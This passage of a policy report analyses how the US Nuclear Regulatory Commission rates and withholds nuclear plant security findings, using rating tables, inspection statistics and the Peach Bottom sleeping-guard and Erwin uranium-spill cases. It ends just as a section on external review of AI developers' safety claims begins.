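| Findings of all kinds | 123 | 64 |
| Green findings | 115 | 57 |
| Greater-than-Green findings | 1 | 0 |
| Violations at the lowest severity level (IV) | 6 | 5 |
| Violations above the lowest severity level | 1 | 2 |
| Force-on-force exercises held | 38 | 33 |
| Effective | 34 | 30 |
| Indeterminate | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
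| Ineffective | 0 | 2 |

Two violations in 2025 were above the lowest severity level, meaning they had, or could have had, at least moderate consequences. Both fall outside the colour scheme, so a reader who looked only at the colours would conclude that no plant had a serious security problem that year.

The one remaining security indicator says even less about differences between plants. Every plant was Green on it throughout 2024.

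### Why a failed exercise counts as Green

All eight ineffective exercises since 2018, including both in 2025, led to Green findings. Each year had between zero and two ineffective exercises.

The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires inspectors to rate the finding Green whenever an exercise is ineffective. An exercise is ineffective if the mock attackers destroy or disable every component of the target set they were sent against. When rating the finding, inspectors do not assess how badly the guards performed or how likely a real attacker would be to succeed.

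This version of the rule came too late to have produced the eight Green findings from 2018 to 2025, which the NRC rated under a method it had issued in 2014 and kept from the public. An undated draft of the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process*, written after October 2018, already proposed rating every ineffective exercise Green. Such a rule would produce eight Greens out of eight, but the 2014 method may have produced the same result in another way.

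The rule is more lenient than the NRC was with Vermont Yankee, where two failed mock attacks in 2001 contributed to a Yellow finding. A Yellow is still possible today. Inspectors can separately rate a flaw in the plant's defensive plan itself under the general method for security findings, and managers can order a further evaluation if the force-on-force method does not fit the case.

The NRC has reasonable grounds for not punishing a plant heavily over one lost exercise. The guards carry simulated weapons, the controllers make mistakes, and the attackers have had help from inspectors who know the plant's weak points. Even if the plant is rated Green, the 2026 rule requires the NRC to review its corrective measures and run another exercise there. But none of this makes a Green rating any more informative to a resident.

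A reader can work out from the 2025 totals that two of the 57 Green findings came from exercises that the guards lost. Among findings from force-on-force inspections, the share was two out of five, compared with zero out of ten in 2024. A resident who sees "Green" beside the local plant cannot tell whether the finding came from a lost exercise or from a minor failure to follow a procedure.

How the NRC now rates ineffective exercises is also unclear. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), issued in July, lists three parts of the rating system. In 2022 the NRC had also listed a fourth, for force-on-force exercises. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), an overview issued the same day, doesn't list that part either, although it still explains who handles a plant's appeal over a force-on-force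 rating.

### What else the colours can cover

In October 2025, Michael King, then acting head of the NRC's staff, asked the Commission to approve a new general method for rating security findings. *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (King, 2025) describes four real findings to justify the change, without naming the plants. These descriptions are unusually helpful for understanding what the public labels mean.

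In the first case, a member of the public walked through an unlocked door into a plant's protected area in 2022. Guards detected the intruder immediately. Some NRC staff thought the rules required a White finding and others a Green one, depending on how many related failures they counted. After a long internal argument, the NRC settled on Green. In the second case, also from 2022, a plant had maintained its vehicle barrier so poorly that a car bomb could have got past it. The NRC first rated this White, then changed the final rating to Green. King thought both final ratings were correct but had taken far too much work.

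The other two findings were nearly identical. At each plant, the backup power supply for security equipment had been out of order for more than a year. Maintenance records showed the problem, but neither company had made the repair a priority. One plant then lost outside power, and its security systems had no power for several hours. The NRC rated that finding Yellow. At the other plant, an inspector discovered the fault before anything happened, and the NRC rated that finding Green. According to King, the only difference between the two was the actual loss of power.

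These plants would have received different public labels. A reader comparing them would have thought the second plant maintained its equipment better, when it had mostly been luckier.

Both faults are rated White under the new method, which the NRC put into force on 9 July 2026 after some changes to the draft. In the method's general flowchart, inspectors now use a table to combine a failure's effect on the plant's protection with the likelihood, from level I to level III, that an attacker would exploit it.

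| Effect on protection | Likelihood I | Likelihood II | Likelihood III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

The backup power fault, for example, affected more than three quarters of the alarm system around the protected area, which is level III. It had lasted more than a year, which is also level III. People with access to the site or its records could have discovered it, which is level II. The average is 2.67, which rounds to III. The effect is medium because, without backup power, an intruder might have entered the protected area undetected. The table rates a level III fault with a medium effect as White. King wrote that the fault would have been Green if it had lasted less than a year.

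Six of the nine boxes are Green, including one in the bottom row. If a gap in a plant's defensive plan would let attackers destroy a complete target set, and the guards could not stop them, the effect is high. But if the gap has existed for less than 30 days and nobody could easily have noticed it, the likelihood is level I and the finding is Green. This makes sense as an estimate of risk, since an attacker would have had little chance to use the gap, but many readers will take "very low significance" to mean that the failure was trivial.

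The new method makes the labels more useful because it is public, so a reader can look up what kinds of failure count as White or Yellow. It should also rate similar faults more consistently, because it depends less on whether an accident happened to expose them. King's staff tried it on 35 earlier findings and got the original colour for all but the two power failures.

### The 48 percent fall in findings

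Findings fell 48 percent between 2024 and 2025, from 123 to 64, while inspections fell 10 percent, from 180 to 162. Findings per inspection fell 42 percent, from 0.68 to 0.40. At the 2024 rate, 162 inspections would have produced about 111 findings. Fewer inspections therefore account for about 12 of the 59-finding decline, and the other 47 or so need a different explanation.

The NRC offers several possibilities in its report for 2025, though it does not present all of them as causes of the fall:

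- **Better performance.** There were far fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment maintenance. The NRC expects cybersecurity findings to keep falling as plants gain experience.
- **The lapse in appropriations.** From 1 October to 12 November 2025 the NRC had no approved budget and paused routine inspections and follow-up reviews.
- **Smaller samples.** From June 2025 inspectors were to check only the minimum number of items that each procedure requires, unless a plant's performance gave them a reason to look at more.
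- **A changed approach.** The NRC was moving towards inspections that concentrate on the riskiest activities and on how well security works in practice.

The NRC also expanded its guidance on resolving issues of very low significance to cover security issues. If inspectors used it to close matters that would once have become Green findings, that would also have lowered the total. The NRC does not give the number of such cases.

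The breakdown by inspection type helps the reader a little. Inspectors can complete several inspection procedures in one visit to a plant, and the NRC counts each one.

| Area, power plants only | Procedures completed, 2024 | Findings, 2024 | Procedures completed, 2025 | Findings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 27 | 56 | 26 | 41 |
| Access control | 57 | 13 | 53 | 3 |
| Force-on-force | 19 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
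| Equipment and maintenance | 34 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Protective strategy | 23 | 6 | 22 | 6 |
| All other areas | 125 | 26 | 151 | 5 |
| Total | 285 | 121 | 285 | 61 |

Inspectors completed 285 procedures in both 2024 and 2025, so by this measure the lapse in appropriations did not reduce the total amount of inspection. It may have changed the mix, since inspectors completed fewer than half as many equipment procedures in 2025 as in 2024. But if each type of procedure had produced findings at its 2024 rate, the 2025 mix would still have led to about 117 findings, and the plants had 61. The lapse could also have moved a few findings into 2026 by delaying follow-up reviews.

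Better performance plausibly explains the 27 percent fall in cybersecurity findings. The NRC began regular cybersecurity inspections only in 2022, and plants usually improve once they know what inspectors look for. Better performance is a less convincing explanation for the other findings, which fell by 69 percent, from 65 to 20, although inspectors completed almost the same number of procedures. Much of that part of the inspection programme had been in place since 2010. A change in how inspectors worked seems more likely than such a large improvement in a single year.

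However, the June guidance on minimum samples cannot alone explain the drop. If findings outside cybersecurity had continued at the 2024 pace from January to May, there would have been about 27 before the guidance came out, but the total for the whole year was 20. So either something else had changed by the spring, or findings were unusually bunched in 2024.

A reader cannot learn much more than this from the totals. Suppose inspectors make 2,000 checks in one year, 6 percent of them reveal a failure, and inspectors record every failure. That gives 120 findings, and the next year there are 60. Perhaps the plants improved, and only 3 percent of the checks revealed a failure. Perhaps the plants were just as bad, but inspectors made only 1,000 checks. Or perhaps inspectors made the same checks, saw the same 120 failures, and decided that half were too minor to record. The public would see the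 same drop in all three cases.

The NRC could separate these explanations fairly easily without identifying any plant. It could publish how many items inspectors checked under each procedure, and how many of the year's findings came before and after the June guidance.

### Comparisons with 2014 and 2015

Comparisons with earlier years are harder. *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that the NRC carried out 242 inspections in 2015, including 22 force-on-force inspections, and recorded 138 findings. That is 0.57 findings per inspection. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that security was worse in 2024 than in 2015, and better in 2025 than in either year.

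But the inspections had changed by 2024, when the NRC's regular cybersecurity programme produced 56 of the 123 findings. Without them there would have been 67, fewer than half the 2015 total. The NRC partly attributes the rise in findings after 2021, which peaked in 2023, to the new cybersecurity inspections. A fair comparison would also remove any cybersecurity findings from the 2015 total. There may have been some, as Power Magazine listed cybersecurity among the areas that the NRC's regular security inspections covered in 2014.

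The same article reports that 115 of 195 regular security inspections in 2014 found no reportable problem, so 80 of them, or 41 percent, found at least one. That is the share of inspections with a finding, while the 0.40 for 2025 is the average number of findings per inspection, and one cybersecurity inspection often produces several. The 64 findings in 2025 could have come from 64 different inspections or from 30, and the totals do not show which.

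Even the figures for force-on-force inspections, which have existed throughout, are hard to compare. UCS counted ten findings from 66 inspections in the report for 2007, and the NRC recorded ten from 19 in 2024. Guards may have got worse, inspectors may have become stricter, or the NRC may have changed what counted as a finding. It revised the rating method for these exercises in 2012 and again in 2014, and readers could not see either version.

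The number of the most serious findings, those above the lowest categories, is steadier, with two each in 2015, 2024 and 2025. Serious lapses seem rare, at least among those the inspectors found and rated as serious, but counts this small are very little evidence of a trend. If such findings occurred at random, a year with two of them would be compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about one every four years to seven a year.

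### How the changes of 2026 break the series

Yearly totals will be even harder to compare from 2026, because the NRC is changing what its inspectors look at, how long they spend on it and what they write down.

The first change is to which failures are counted. Only failures that are more than minor become findings, and the Commission's memorandum of 25 March 2026 approved new criteria for deciding which ones are. The NRC applied these criteria to security in the July rating method. A failure that does not reach even the "low" row of the general table is now minor, so it is not counted.

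The yearly total depends partly on which failures the NRC counts as minor. Suppose an employee leaves unsecured a Safeguards Information document that would be of little help to an attacker. The NRC's draft of its new method would have rated this Green and added one to the total. The final version rates it minor, so it adds nothing, though the plant must still correct it. Separate rules for sorting minor cybersecurity failures from findings took effect in May with the NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). Two thirds of the plants' findings in 2025 were in cybersecurity, so even a modest change in how those failures are sorted could change the total substantially.

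The second change is in the amount of inspection. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), King, by then the permanent head of the staff, estimated that the revisions would cut regular security inspection hours by about 50 percent. The NRC's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), likewise describes security inspections that need about half the previous resources.

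The Commission's memorandum of 2 April approved most of the plan. Two new procedures replace eight of the existing eleven. Inspectors based at each plant will use one to watch daily security operations, and visiting specialists will use the other to examine a selection of security activities every year. Inspections of nuclear material accounting will happen only when needed. Cybersecurity inspections will happen every three years instead of every two, or about a third fewer each year. At the 2025 rate of about 1.6 findings per inspection, this reduction alone would remove roughly 14 findings from the yearly total, even if no plant became more secure.

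The staff argue that inspectors can do this without missing anything important, because the old procedures overlapped and spent too much effort on separate requirements. They may be right. But the number of findings will fall either way, and the published total could look the same whether inspectors have stopped recording things that did not matter or are missing things that do.

The NRC cut the number of force-on-force exercises per inspection from two to one on 1 January 2026. King's staff asked to go back to two because a single exercise can end quickly, test only one line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do, but the Commission kept it at one. Ineffective exercises averaged one a year over the eight years to 2025. With half as many exercises and guards of the same ability, there would be about one every two years.

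The exercises may also get easier. King told the Commission that the staff were introducing a scoring system to limit how many of the design basis threat's capabilities a single scenario could use against a plant. The industry was developing the system, and the staff would evaluate it before using it. The staff also planned to stop testing certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. Plants will be able to have a larger role in writing the scenarios, although the NRC must still approve them. Each change has a practical justification and would probably reduce the number of failures.

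The categories are changing as well. The method that took effect in January has no "marginal" result, so an exercise in which the attackers destroyed part of a target set would presumably now count as effective. The Commission has since approved a further revision of how the NRC describes outcomes, which emphasizes learning from weaknesses and correcting them. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. Even if the NRC still publishes a figure for ineffective exercises then, it would be barely comparable to the 2025 figure.

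The Commission has told its staff to adjust their oversight promptly if they see security getting significantly worse. The staff will have the detailed findings to help them notice this, but outsiders will depend on totals that should fall anyway. Outsiders could interpret those totals better if the NRC reviewed the 64 findings from 2025 and published how many would still count as findings under the July 2026 rules. King's trial of the new method does not show how many would, because it tested only whether existing findings kept their colours.

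### What the action matrix gives away

Published results sometimes reveal more than the NRC intends. The NRC uses the label "greater-than-Green" to hide whether a finding is White, Yellow or Red. But it also publishes each plant's column in the action matrix, which depends partly on the true colour, so the column can help a reader work out the colour.

In late 2012, just after the NRC had put security back into the main matrix, a reader could work out the colour of a plant's security finding if it was the only one and the plant's safety ratings were all Green. The website showed the finding in blue, which then stood for anything above Green, but the plant's column in the matrix gave away the actual colour. One White finding put an otherwise clean plant in the second column, one Yellow put it in the third, and one Red put it in the fourth.

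| What the public sees, with all safety ratings Green | What the hidden colour must be |
|---|---|
| One blue finding, second column | White |
| One blue finding, third column | Yellow |
| One blue finding, fourth column | Red |
| Two blue findings, third column | Two Whites, or a White and a Yellow |

The inference is most reliable when a plant has no other problems. It is less certain when the plant has two security findings, as the last row shows. If a Red safety finding has already put the plant in the fourth column, a blue finding could be any of the three colours. The NRC could also depart from the matrix in unusual cases, which would mislead anyone using this method.

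The NRC had kept a separate matrix for security because it knew that the column could give information away. In 2012 it tried to solve this by disclosing that there was a security finding and using the blue label to hide how serious it was. The label could not hide the seriousness of a single finding at an otherwise clean plant, because the finding's real colour still determined the column.

The NRC may have decided that assessing each plant as a whole was worth allowing this inference. It could have prevented the inference by withholding the column too, but then residents would have lost useful information about safety. It could also have published the colour. For a plant with one security finding and no other problems, publishing it would have given an attacker no new information, and ordinary readers would not have needed to know how the matrix works.

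Under the July 2026 rating method, neither the general table nor any of the decision trees goes above Yellow. For most physical security failures, a reader can now take "greater-than-Green" to mean White or Yellow, even without looking at the column. A Red would require a less common route, such as the special review for rare cases that the method does not fit.

King's 2025 paper, which the NRC published, disclosed more than the column does. It gave the exact colour of a real finding, the fault behind it and the event that exposed it, a loss of outside power. It did not name the plant, but such losses are normally public as a safety matter, so a patient reader might be able to match the finding with a greater-than-Green label from about the same time.

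## Whether secrecy weakens correction and accountability

People who live near a nuclear plant would have less reason to ask for its security findings if they could rely on the NRC to notice faults and make companies fix them in private. Critics of the 2004 policy doubt that residents can rely on the NRC in this way, because they believe publicity is what makes plants and regulators act. Two cases from 2007 give mixed evidence. At the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC dismissed a warning about sleeping guards, but acted the same day a television reporter said he had them on film. At a fuel factory in Erwin, Tennessee, the NRC dealt quickly with a dangerous uranium spill but did not tell the public about it for 13 months.

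### The warning about Peach Bottom

Exelon ran Peach Bottom, and Wackenhut supplied the guards. In late March 2007, a former Wackenhut security manager gave the NRC's inspectors at the plant a letter on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain themselves. He wrote that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer, and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He believed that Exelon and the NRC both knew about this and did not really want to find out. He suggested putting cameras in the guard towers and in the "staging area", the ready room where guards who are not on patrol wait in case of an attack. The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, later investigated what happened to the letter.

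The NRC's Region I office was sceptical. In 2005 it had received complaints about fatigue, retaliation and guards sleeping in the towers at Peach Bottom, and had confirmed none of them. One engineer also thought the letter contradicted itself, because the manager wrote that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers but also that the sleepers lay on the floor out of sight. The writer of an internal NRC note made the same point, but added that the agency needed to refer the claim about what the NRC itself knew to the Inspector General.

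The manager had asked the NRC not to contact him, and the agency complied. He later told the Inspector General that he had wondered whether it would call anyway, and that he could have named guards who would confirm the story. The NRC may have missed its best lead because it honored his request for confidentiality.

On 30 April Region I passed the concerns to Exelon and asked the company to look into them, but did not mention that guards were waking one another for radio checks or that the manager had suggested watching the ready room. The same day, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at the plant. According to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), at least two of them knew about the warning, but the agency did not change the inspection to follow it up. The inspectors toured three guard towers, among other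 places, and reported no inattentive guards.

Exelon had two investigators from its corporate staff look into the complaint. They interviewed five managers and nine guards, reviewed records of working hours, and found nothing to support it. They never visited the ready room, and they interviewed nobody from the team later filmed, because that team was off duty at the time.

A Region I inspector who read Exelon's reply doubted that supervisors' visits would catch many sleeping guards, since a guard in a tower would know that someone was coming. He called the plant to ask how the random radio checks worked and was satisfied with the answer. Region I closed the case as unsubstantiated on 22 August.

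### What the film changed

On 10 September, 19 days later, a reporter from the New York station WCBS told Region I that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, but would not give details. Region I met the same day, decided that the matter could be serious, and told Exelon. NRC inspectors at the plant then began checking on the guards outside normal hours.

A guard had filmed the video on four occasions between March and August. It showed ten members of one team, on day and night shifts, in the ready room. Supervisors could not check the room unannounced because the door was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

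The response went well beyond Peach Bottom:

- From 21 to 28 September, a special NRC team inspected the plant.
- On 27 September, the NRC sent a security advisory to reactor operators nationwide.
- At the end of September, Exelon decided to drop Wackenhut and employ its own guards.
- In October and December, the NRC held public meetings near the plant.
- On 12 December, the NRC sent every reactor operator its questions about guards' attentiveness.
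- On 13 December, the NRC approved more security oversight at Peach Bottom than it had already scheduled for 2008.

The NRC (2007) told Senator Arlen Specter that inspectors based at other plants had also begun making unannounced visits to guard posts, including at night and on weekends. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) quoted an unnamed plant operator who had told his staff to watch for inattentive guards and long hours "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". The remark gives some support to POGO's view that one plant's embarrassment makes others more careful, but it is a single remark in an advocacy group's comments.

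Exelon made at least one improvement without the pressure of publicity. In July, two months before the reporter called, it moved the ready room to a place where the lighting and temperature made it easier to stay awake. The special team found that the sleeping had weakened parts of the plant's defences but had not significantly degraded its security overall.

The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of better evidence. On 10 September nobody at the NRC had seen the reporter's video, and the reporter had told them less than the manager had in March. Region I may have reacted to the prospect of a broadcast. Or it may have assumed that a reporter who claimed to have a video probably had one, and a video is far more convincing than a letter from a man whose earlier complaints the NRC had not confirmed. The Inspector General called Region I's treatment of the two warnings inconsistent,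 though POGO thought "incompetent" was a better word.

### Two reviews of the same failure

The NRC's review team and the Inspector General reached different conclusions about how Region I had handled the March warning. Under NRC rules, staff were not supposed to send a company allegations against its own management. The Inspector General found that two of the three concerns were allegations of this kind. One was that guards feared retaliation by Exelon's managers, and the other was that those managers knew about the sleeping and weren't doing enough about it. The NRC team thought the staff had followed the agency's process for two of the three concerns, and mainly criticised how they had assessed Exelon's answer to the third.

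The team also doubted that a more thorough inquiry would have exposed the sleepers before September, and it had some reason to. Even after the reporter's call, inspectors who made extra checks at Peach Bottom caught nobody asleep, and guards from the filmed team told investigators they knew of no inattentiveness. Some of the manager's suggestions, such as watching the towers from a hillside, could have endangered inspectors by startling armed guards.

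But Region I had not asked the manager for names, which was an obvious step. Ordinary inspections could also find inattentive guards, as NRC inspectors did during routine tours of the Indian Point and Beaver Valley plants in 2007.

The review team was not fully independent. The engineer who led it had played no part in handling the warning, but Region I's deputy administrator oversaw the work. POGO (2007) had asked the NRC that September to keep Region I out of the special inspection at Peach Bottom and to let the Inspector General investigate that office. The later review had the same conflict of interest.

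Publishing security ratings would not have exposed the sleeping guards, because the NRC had no finding about them until after the film. The case is better evidence about how a regulator treats a warning that only it and the company know about. Once the story was out, the NRC was much more open than its usual policy required. It published the review team's report in February 2008 and told two senators that its executive director had directed senior officials the same day to evaluate the recommendations and propose follow-up actions (NRC, 2008).

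### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services processes highly enriched uranium for the US Navy's reactors at its factory in Erwin. The NRC licenses the factory, but the Reactor Oversight Process does not cover it because it is not a power plant. The factory had a safety failure in 2006. The secrecy came from a security concern, since highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb.

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked into a glove box, an enclosure for handling dangerous materials, and spilled onto the floor. Enough solution could have collected there or in a nearby elevator pit to start a nuclear chain reaction. The NRC later told Congress that a chain reaction would probably have exposed at least one worker to enough radiation to cause acute illness or death.

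The NRC acted quickly. By 18 March the company had agreed to keep that part of the factory shut while it investigated and worked out how to prevent another spill, according to the NRC's *Processing of Special Nuclear Material Currently in the BLEU Preparation Facility Systems* (2006). Some state and local officials also knew about the spill. NRC chairman Klein (2007) told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that an inspector had talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after it, and that Tennessee's radiation agency had received an inspection report in June 2006.

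Congress and the public learned of the spill only in April 2007, from a yearly NRC report on abnormal events. Even then, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy shrouds accident at nuclear plant*, Congress learned which factory was involved only because NRC commissioner Gregory Jaczko named it.

The delay resulted from a policy the NRC adopted in August 2004, the same month it stopped publishing security ratings. The Energy Department's naval reactors office had warned that an attacker could benefit from combining public documents about Erwin and a similar factory in Lynchburg, Virginia. The NRC responded by marking all correspondence about the factories' naval work "Official Use Only" and removing 1,740 documents from its public archive.

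The NRC also withheld the policy itself. Klein gave five reasons, including that the paper setting out the policy mentioned a classified request, described the collections from which the NRC would remove documents, and contained the NRC's plan for telling people about its policy on public access.

### The lost chance of a hearing

In February 2007 an NRC order changed the factory's licence to require safety improvements. The Atomic Energy Act lets anyone affected by such a change ask for a hearing, and the order gave them 20 days to do so. But it was marked "Official Use Only", so the public could not read it, and no member of the public asked for a hearing.

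The NRC finally published the order in July 2007 and announced in September that it had received six requests (NRC, 2007). Klein admitted that the agency "did not explicitly address" the public's hearing rights when it adopted the policy in 2004. He said it had continued to announce significant licensing actions, such as the proposed renewal of the Lynchburg factory's licence, but conceded that it had not published most licence amendments and proposed enforcement actions.

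Leaders of both parties on the House committee objected. Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, the senior Republicans on the committee and one of its subcommittees, wrote to Klein on 3 July 2007. They agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information about Erwin, but complained that it had also withheld many documents unrelated to security. The Democratic chairmen, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, wrote the same day to ask who had approved the policy and whether the NRC had protected people's legal rights.

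On 31 August the Commission overturned the policy. The NRC had about 1,900 unpublished documents on the two factories from 2004 onwards, and the Commission told its staff to release the most important ones with only the sensitive parts blacked out. It expected the work to continue until May 2008. Stupak still wanted to know why the NRC had not fined the company, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007). Nobody in Congress could have asked the NRC that question while the spill was secret.

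The committee should not get all the credit for the reversal, because the Commission had ordered a review on 22 June, eleven days before the letters, according to the NRC (2007). But CBS News reported that the Associated Press had revealed the policy in May, and the committee's staff were already asking the NRC about it in June, so press and congressional attention could have prompted the review as well.

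### What two cases can show

The dates show how differently secrecy worked out in the two places.

| | Peach Bottom | Erwin |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reaches the NRC | Warning received on 27 March 2007 | Spill on 6 March 2006 |
| NRC response | Refers the warning to Exelon and closes the case; acts on 10 September 2007 | Company agrees by 18 March 2006 to keep the unit shut |
| Time to effective action | 167 days | 12 days at most |
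| Public learns of it | September 2007 | April 2007 |

Erwin shows that a regulator can correct a serious problem without the public watching. Secrecy there did more damage to accountability than to correction, because it kept people from challenging the new licence terms or asking why the company had escaped a fine. At Peach Bottom, the NRC failed to correct the problem until an outsider had evidence of it. An ordinary resident in the summer of 2006 or 2007 could not have told whether the regulator was correcting problems at the local plant.

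Two cases cannot show how often either outcome occurs. Both are famous because the secrecy broke down. Few people outside the NRC would have heard of any other warnings that it handled well in private, or of any that it wrongly dismissed when there was no video evidence of the problem. Neither case is a direct test of withholding security ratings. At Peach Bottom there was no rating to withhold, and the Erwin policy also hid safety documents of a kind that the NRC continued to publish for power plants.

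The NRC could learn more from its own files about whether secrecy slows repairs. It stopped publishing security findings in 2004 but kept publishing safety findings, which can serve as a comparison. Suppose plants took 60 days on average to repair both kinds of fault before the change, and afterwards safety repairs still took 60 days but security repairs took 90. That would suggest secrecy had slowed repairs.

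It would not be conclusive, because plants were also adapting to a tougher design basis threat at the time, and some security repairs may have become harder. The NRC could also check whether security repairs got faster again after 2006, when it began releasing cover letters, and after 2012, when it put security back in the main action matrix. If they did, publicity would be a more likely explanation.

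### Confidential ratings among chief executives

The US nuclear industry rates its own plants but keeps the grades from the public. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade one another's plants. Chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

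Secrecy may help such a system. Inspecting engineers from other companies can be blunt, and the plant's staff can admit problems, if none of it will appear in a newspaper. An executive may also care more about the opinion of people who know how to run a reactor than about a headline. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling.

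The effect of the confidential grades is hard to isolate. US plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but the NRC was inspecting them throughout and published its own ratings for part of that time. The institute also concentrates on how well companies operate their plants rather than on guards and fences. And peer pressure works only on problems that peers discover, so a bad grade for sleeping guards could not have shamed an Exelon executive if the inspectors had never caught the guards sleeping.

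Judith Hibbard and colleagues reported in 2003 that Wisconsin hospitals whose ratings were public did more to improve in areas where they had scored badly than hospitals that received their ratings privately. The hospitals with public ratings had not been chosen at random, and hospitals may have more reason to protect their reputations than power plants do, since patients can go elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that publishing ratings can lead to more improvement than private feedback alone.

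Companies can also combine confidential peer review with public ratings. Nuclear plants already get private grades from the institute and public safety ratings from the NRC, so publishing more about security would not require giving up the private reviews.

### Congress and its auditors

When the public cannot read the findings, people with access may be able to read them on its behalf. Members of Congress receive the details that the NRC leaves out of its public yearly report, and in the Erwin case a determined committee made use of such access. In July 2007 committee staff with security clearances read the classified letter behind the policy, so they could judge, as no outside critic could, whether the Energy Department's concerns justified so much secrecy.

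However, the NRC had not told the committee about the spill, so the committee learned of it more than a year late. Access to secret documents is of limited use to people who do not know there is something to look for. Barton and Whitfield seem to have recognised this, because they asked the NRC to notify the committee's staff promptly of any future incident at Erwin that it classed as "Official Use Only".

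The GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and has more time for this work than most members do. In September 2003 its auditors reported that NRC inspectors often classed security problems as "non-cited violations". Plants did not have to reply in writing to these violations, and inspectors did not have to verify that plants had fixed the problems. One guard had slept on duty for more than half an hour, and the NRC treated this as a non-cited violation partly because nobody had attacked the plant while the guard was asleep. The auditors thought that such decisions could make plants look more secure than they were.

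The security ratings were still on the NRC's website when the GAO published its audit. A resident could look up a plant's colour ratings, but could not tell whether inspectors had been too lenient in the cases behind them. So auditors can be useful even when ratings are public. But four years later the NRC had another problem with sleeping guards, so a critical audit did not guarantee that the agency would take the next warning seriously.

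In 2006 the GAO examined how the NRC had set the new design basis threat. It found that the NRC had changed some of its staff's proposals, including on weapons, after the industry objected. This gave the impression that the NRC had considered what companies were willing to defend against as well as what attackers might do. The GAO's public report described this without revealing which weapons were in dispute, which makes it a good example of what cleared readers can disclose about a secret standard.

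### The Inspector General

The Inspector General can read internal e-mails and interview NRC staff, which made the Peach Bottom inquiry far more informative than a rating would have been. It revealed which facts Region I had left out of its letter to Exelon and which checks its staff had not made. But the inquiry began only after POGO wrote to the Inspector General in September 2007, when the guards had already been filmed. The Inspector General's website lists no recommendations from NRC's Response to Security-Related Concerns at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station.

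A more recent example is the *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General published in June 2026. Its auditors called the programme "fundamentally robust" and able to adapt to new threats. By "robust" they meant that the NRC had qualified inspectors, sound procedures and enough resources. A reader might mistake this for a finding that nuclear plants are well protected against hackers. NRC inspectors had found hundreds of deficiencies at the plants since 2022.

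The auditors explained what they meant, so readers can see what the verdict covers. They also reported that the NRC's guidance was unclear, that the agency had not properly defined how inspectors should keep up their qualifications, that some of the work was repetitive, and that staff did not always record their hours accurately. The NRC had 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of whom had less than a year's experience.

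The unclear guidance matters most to an outsider because it led to inconsistent interpretations during inspections. After each inspection, NRC staff meet to discuss the findings, and the regional office can change or overturn their severity. The public cannot follow these discussions, but the audit shows that they partly determine a year's total of findings.

The audit also helps show the size of the recent cuts, which would be difficult to work out from the number of findings alone. Until 2026, a team had two NRC inspectors and two contractors, and the NRC carried out 27 cybersecurity inspections a year. Now a team has two inspectors and one contractor, and the NRC plans 19 inspections a year. If every team member attends each inspection, the total falls from 108 individual visits a year to 57, a cut of 47 percent.

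### A panel of cleared outsiders

Auditors and inspectors general mostly check whether the NRC does its job properly, but they do not regularly check whether the public summary of security findings fairly reflects the withheld findings. In 2008 UCS proposed a panel to make that comparison.

The panel would have included at least one person each from public interest organisations, state governments, the press, congressional staff and the nuclear industry. Every member would have needed clearance to read sensitive security information. They would have compared the secret and public versions of the NRC's yearly report to Congress, and could also have read the force-on-force inspection reports behind it. The NRC could then have published a letter from the panel with the yearly report, much as it receives public letters from its existing committee of outside experts on reactor safety. UCS thought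 that about three years would be enough to show whether the agency was being open.

Such a letter could have answered some questions that the yearly totals leave open. For example, the panel might have written that most Green findings really were minor but a few involved serious lapses. Readers would not have learned which plants were involved. They would have had more reason to believe the NRC's summary if a critic of the agency and an industry representative had both signed the letter.

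The panel would also have had weaknesses. A reporter on the panel would have had to keep secrets from readers, and a member who disagreed with the others might have been unable to explain why in public. Three years also now looks too short, because a panel that finished in 2011 or 2012 could not have assessed whether the fall in findings in 2025 reflected better security.

The panel would probably have noticed something like the Erwin policy, since its job was to look at what the NRC was withholding. It would have been less likely to catch the problem at Peach Bottom, because the inspection reports had no record of guards sleeping and the manager's letter was in a separate file of complaints that the panel would have needed to know about to request.

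## How verdicts on AI safeguards are published with the details held back

In 2008 UCS wanted outsiders to read the NRC's withheld findings and tell the public whether the agency's summary was fair. Some AI developers now allow a similar check. They publish conclusions about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work, withhold part of the evidence, and let a reviewer read more than the public can. The clearest record of such reviews comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Most of its reviews concern Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

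### Anthropic's risk reports

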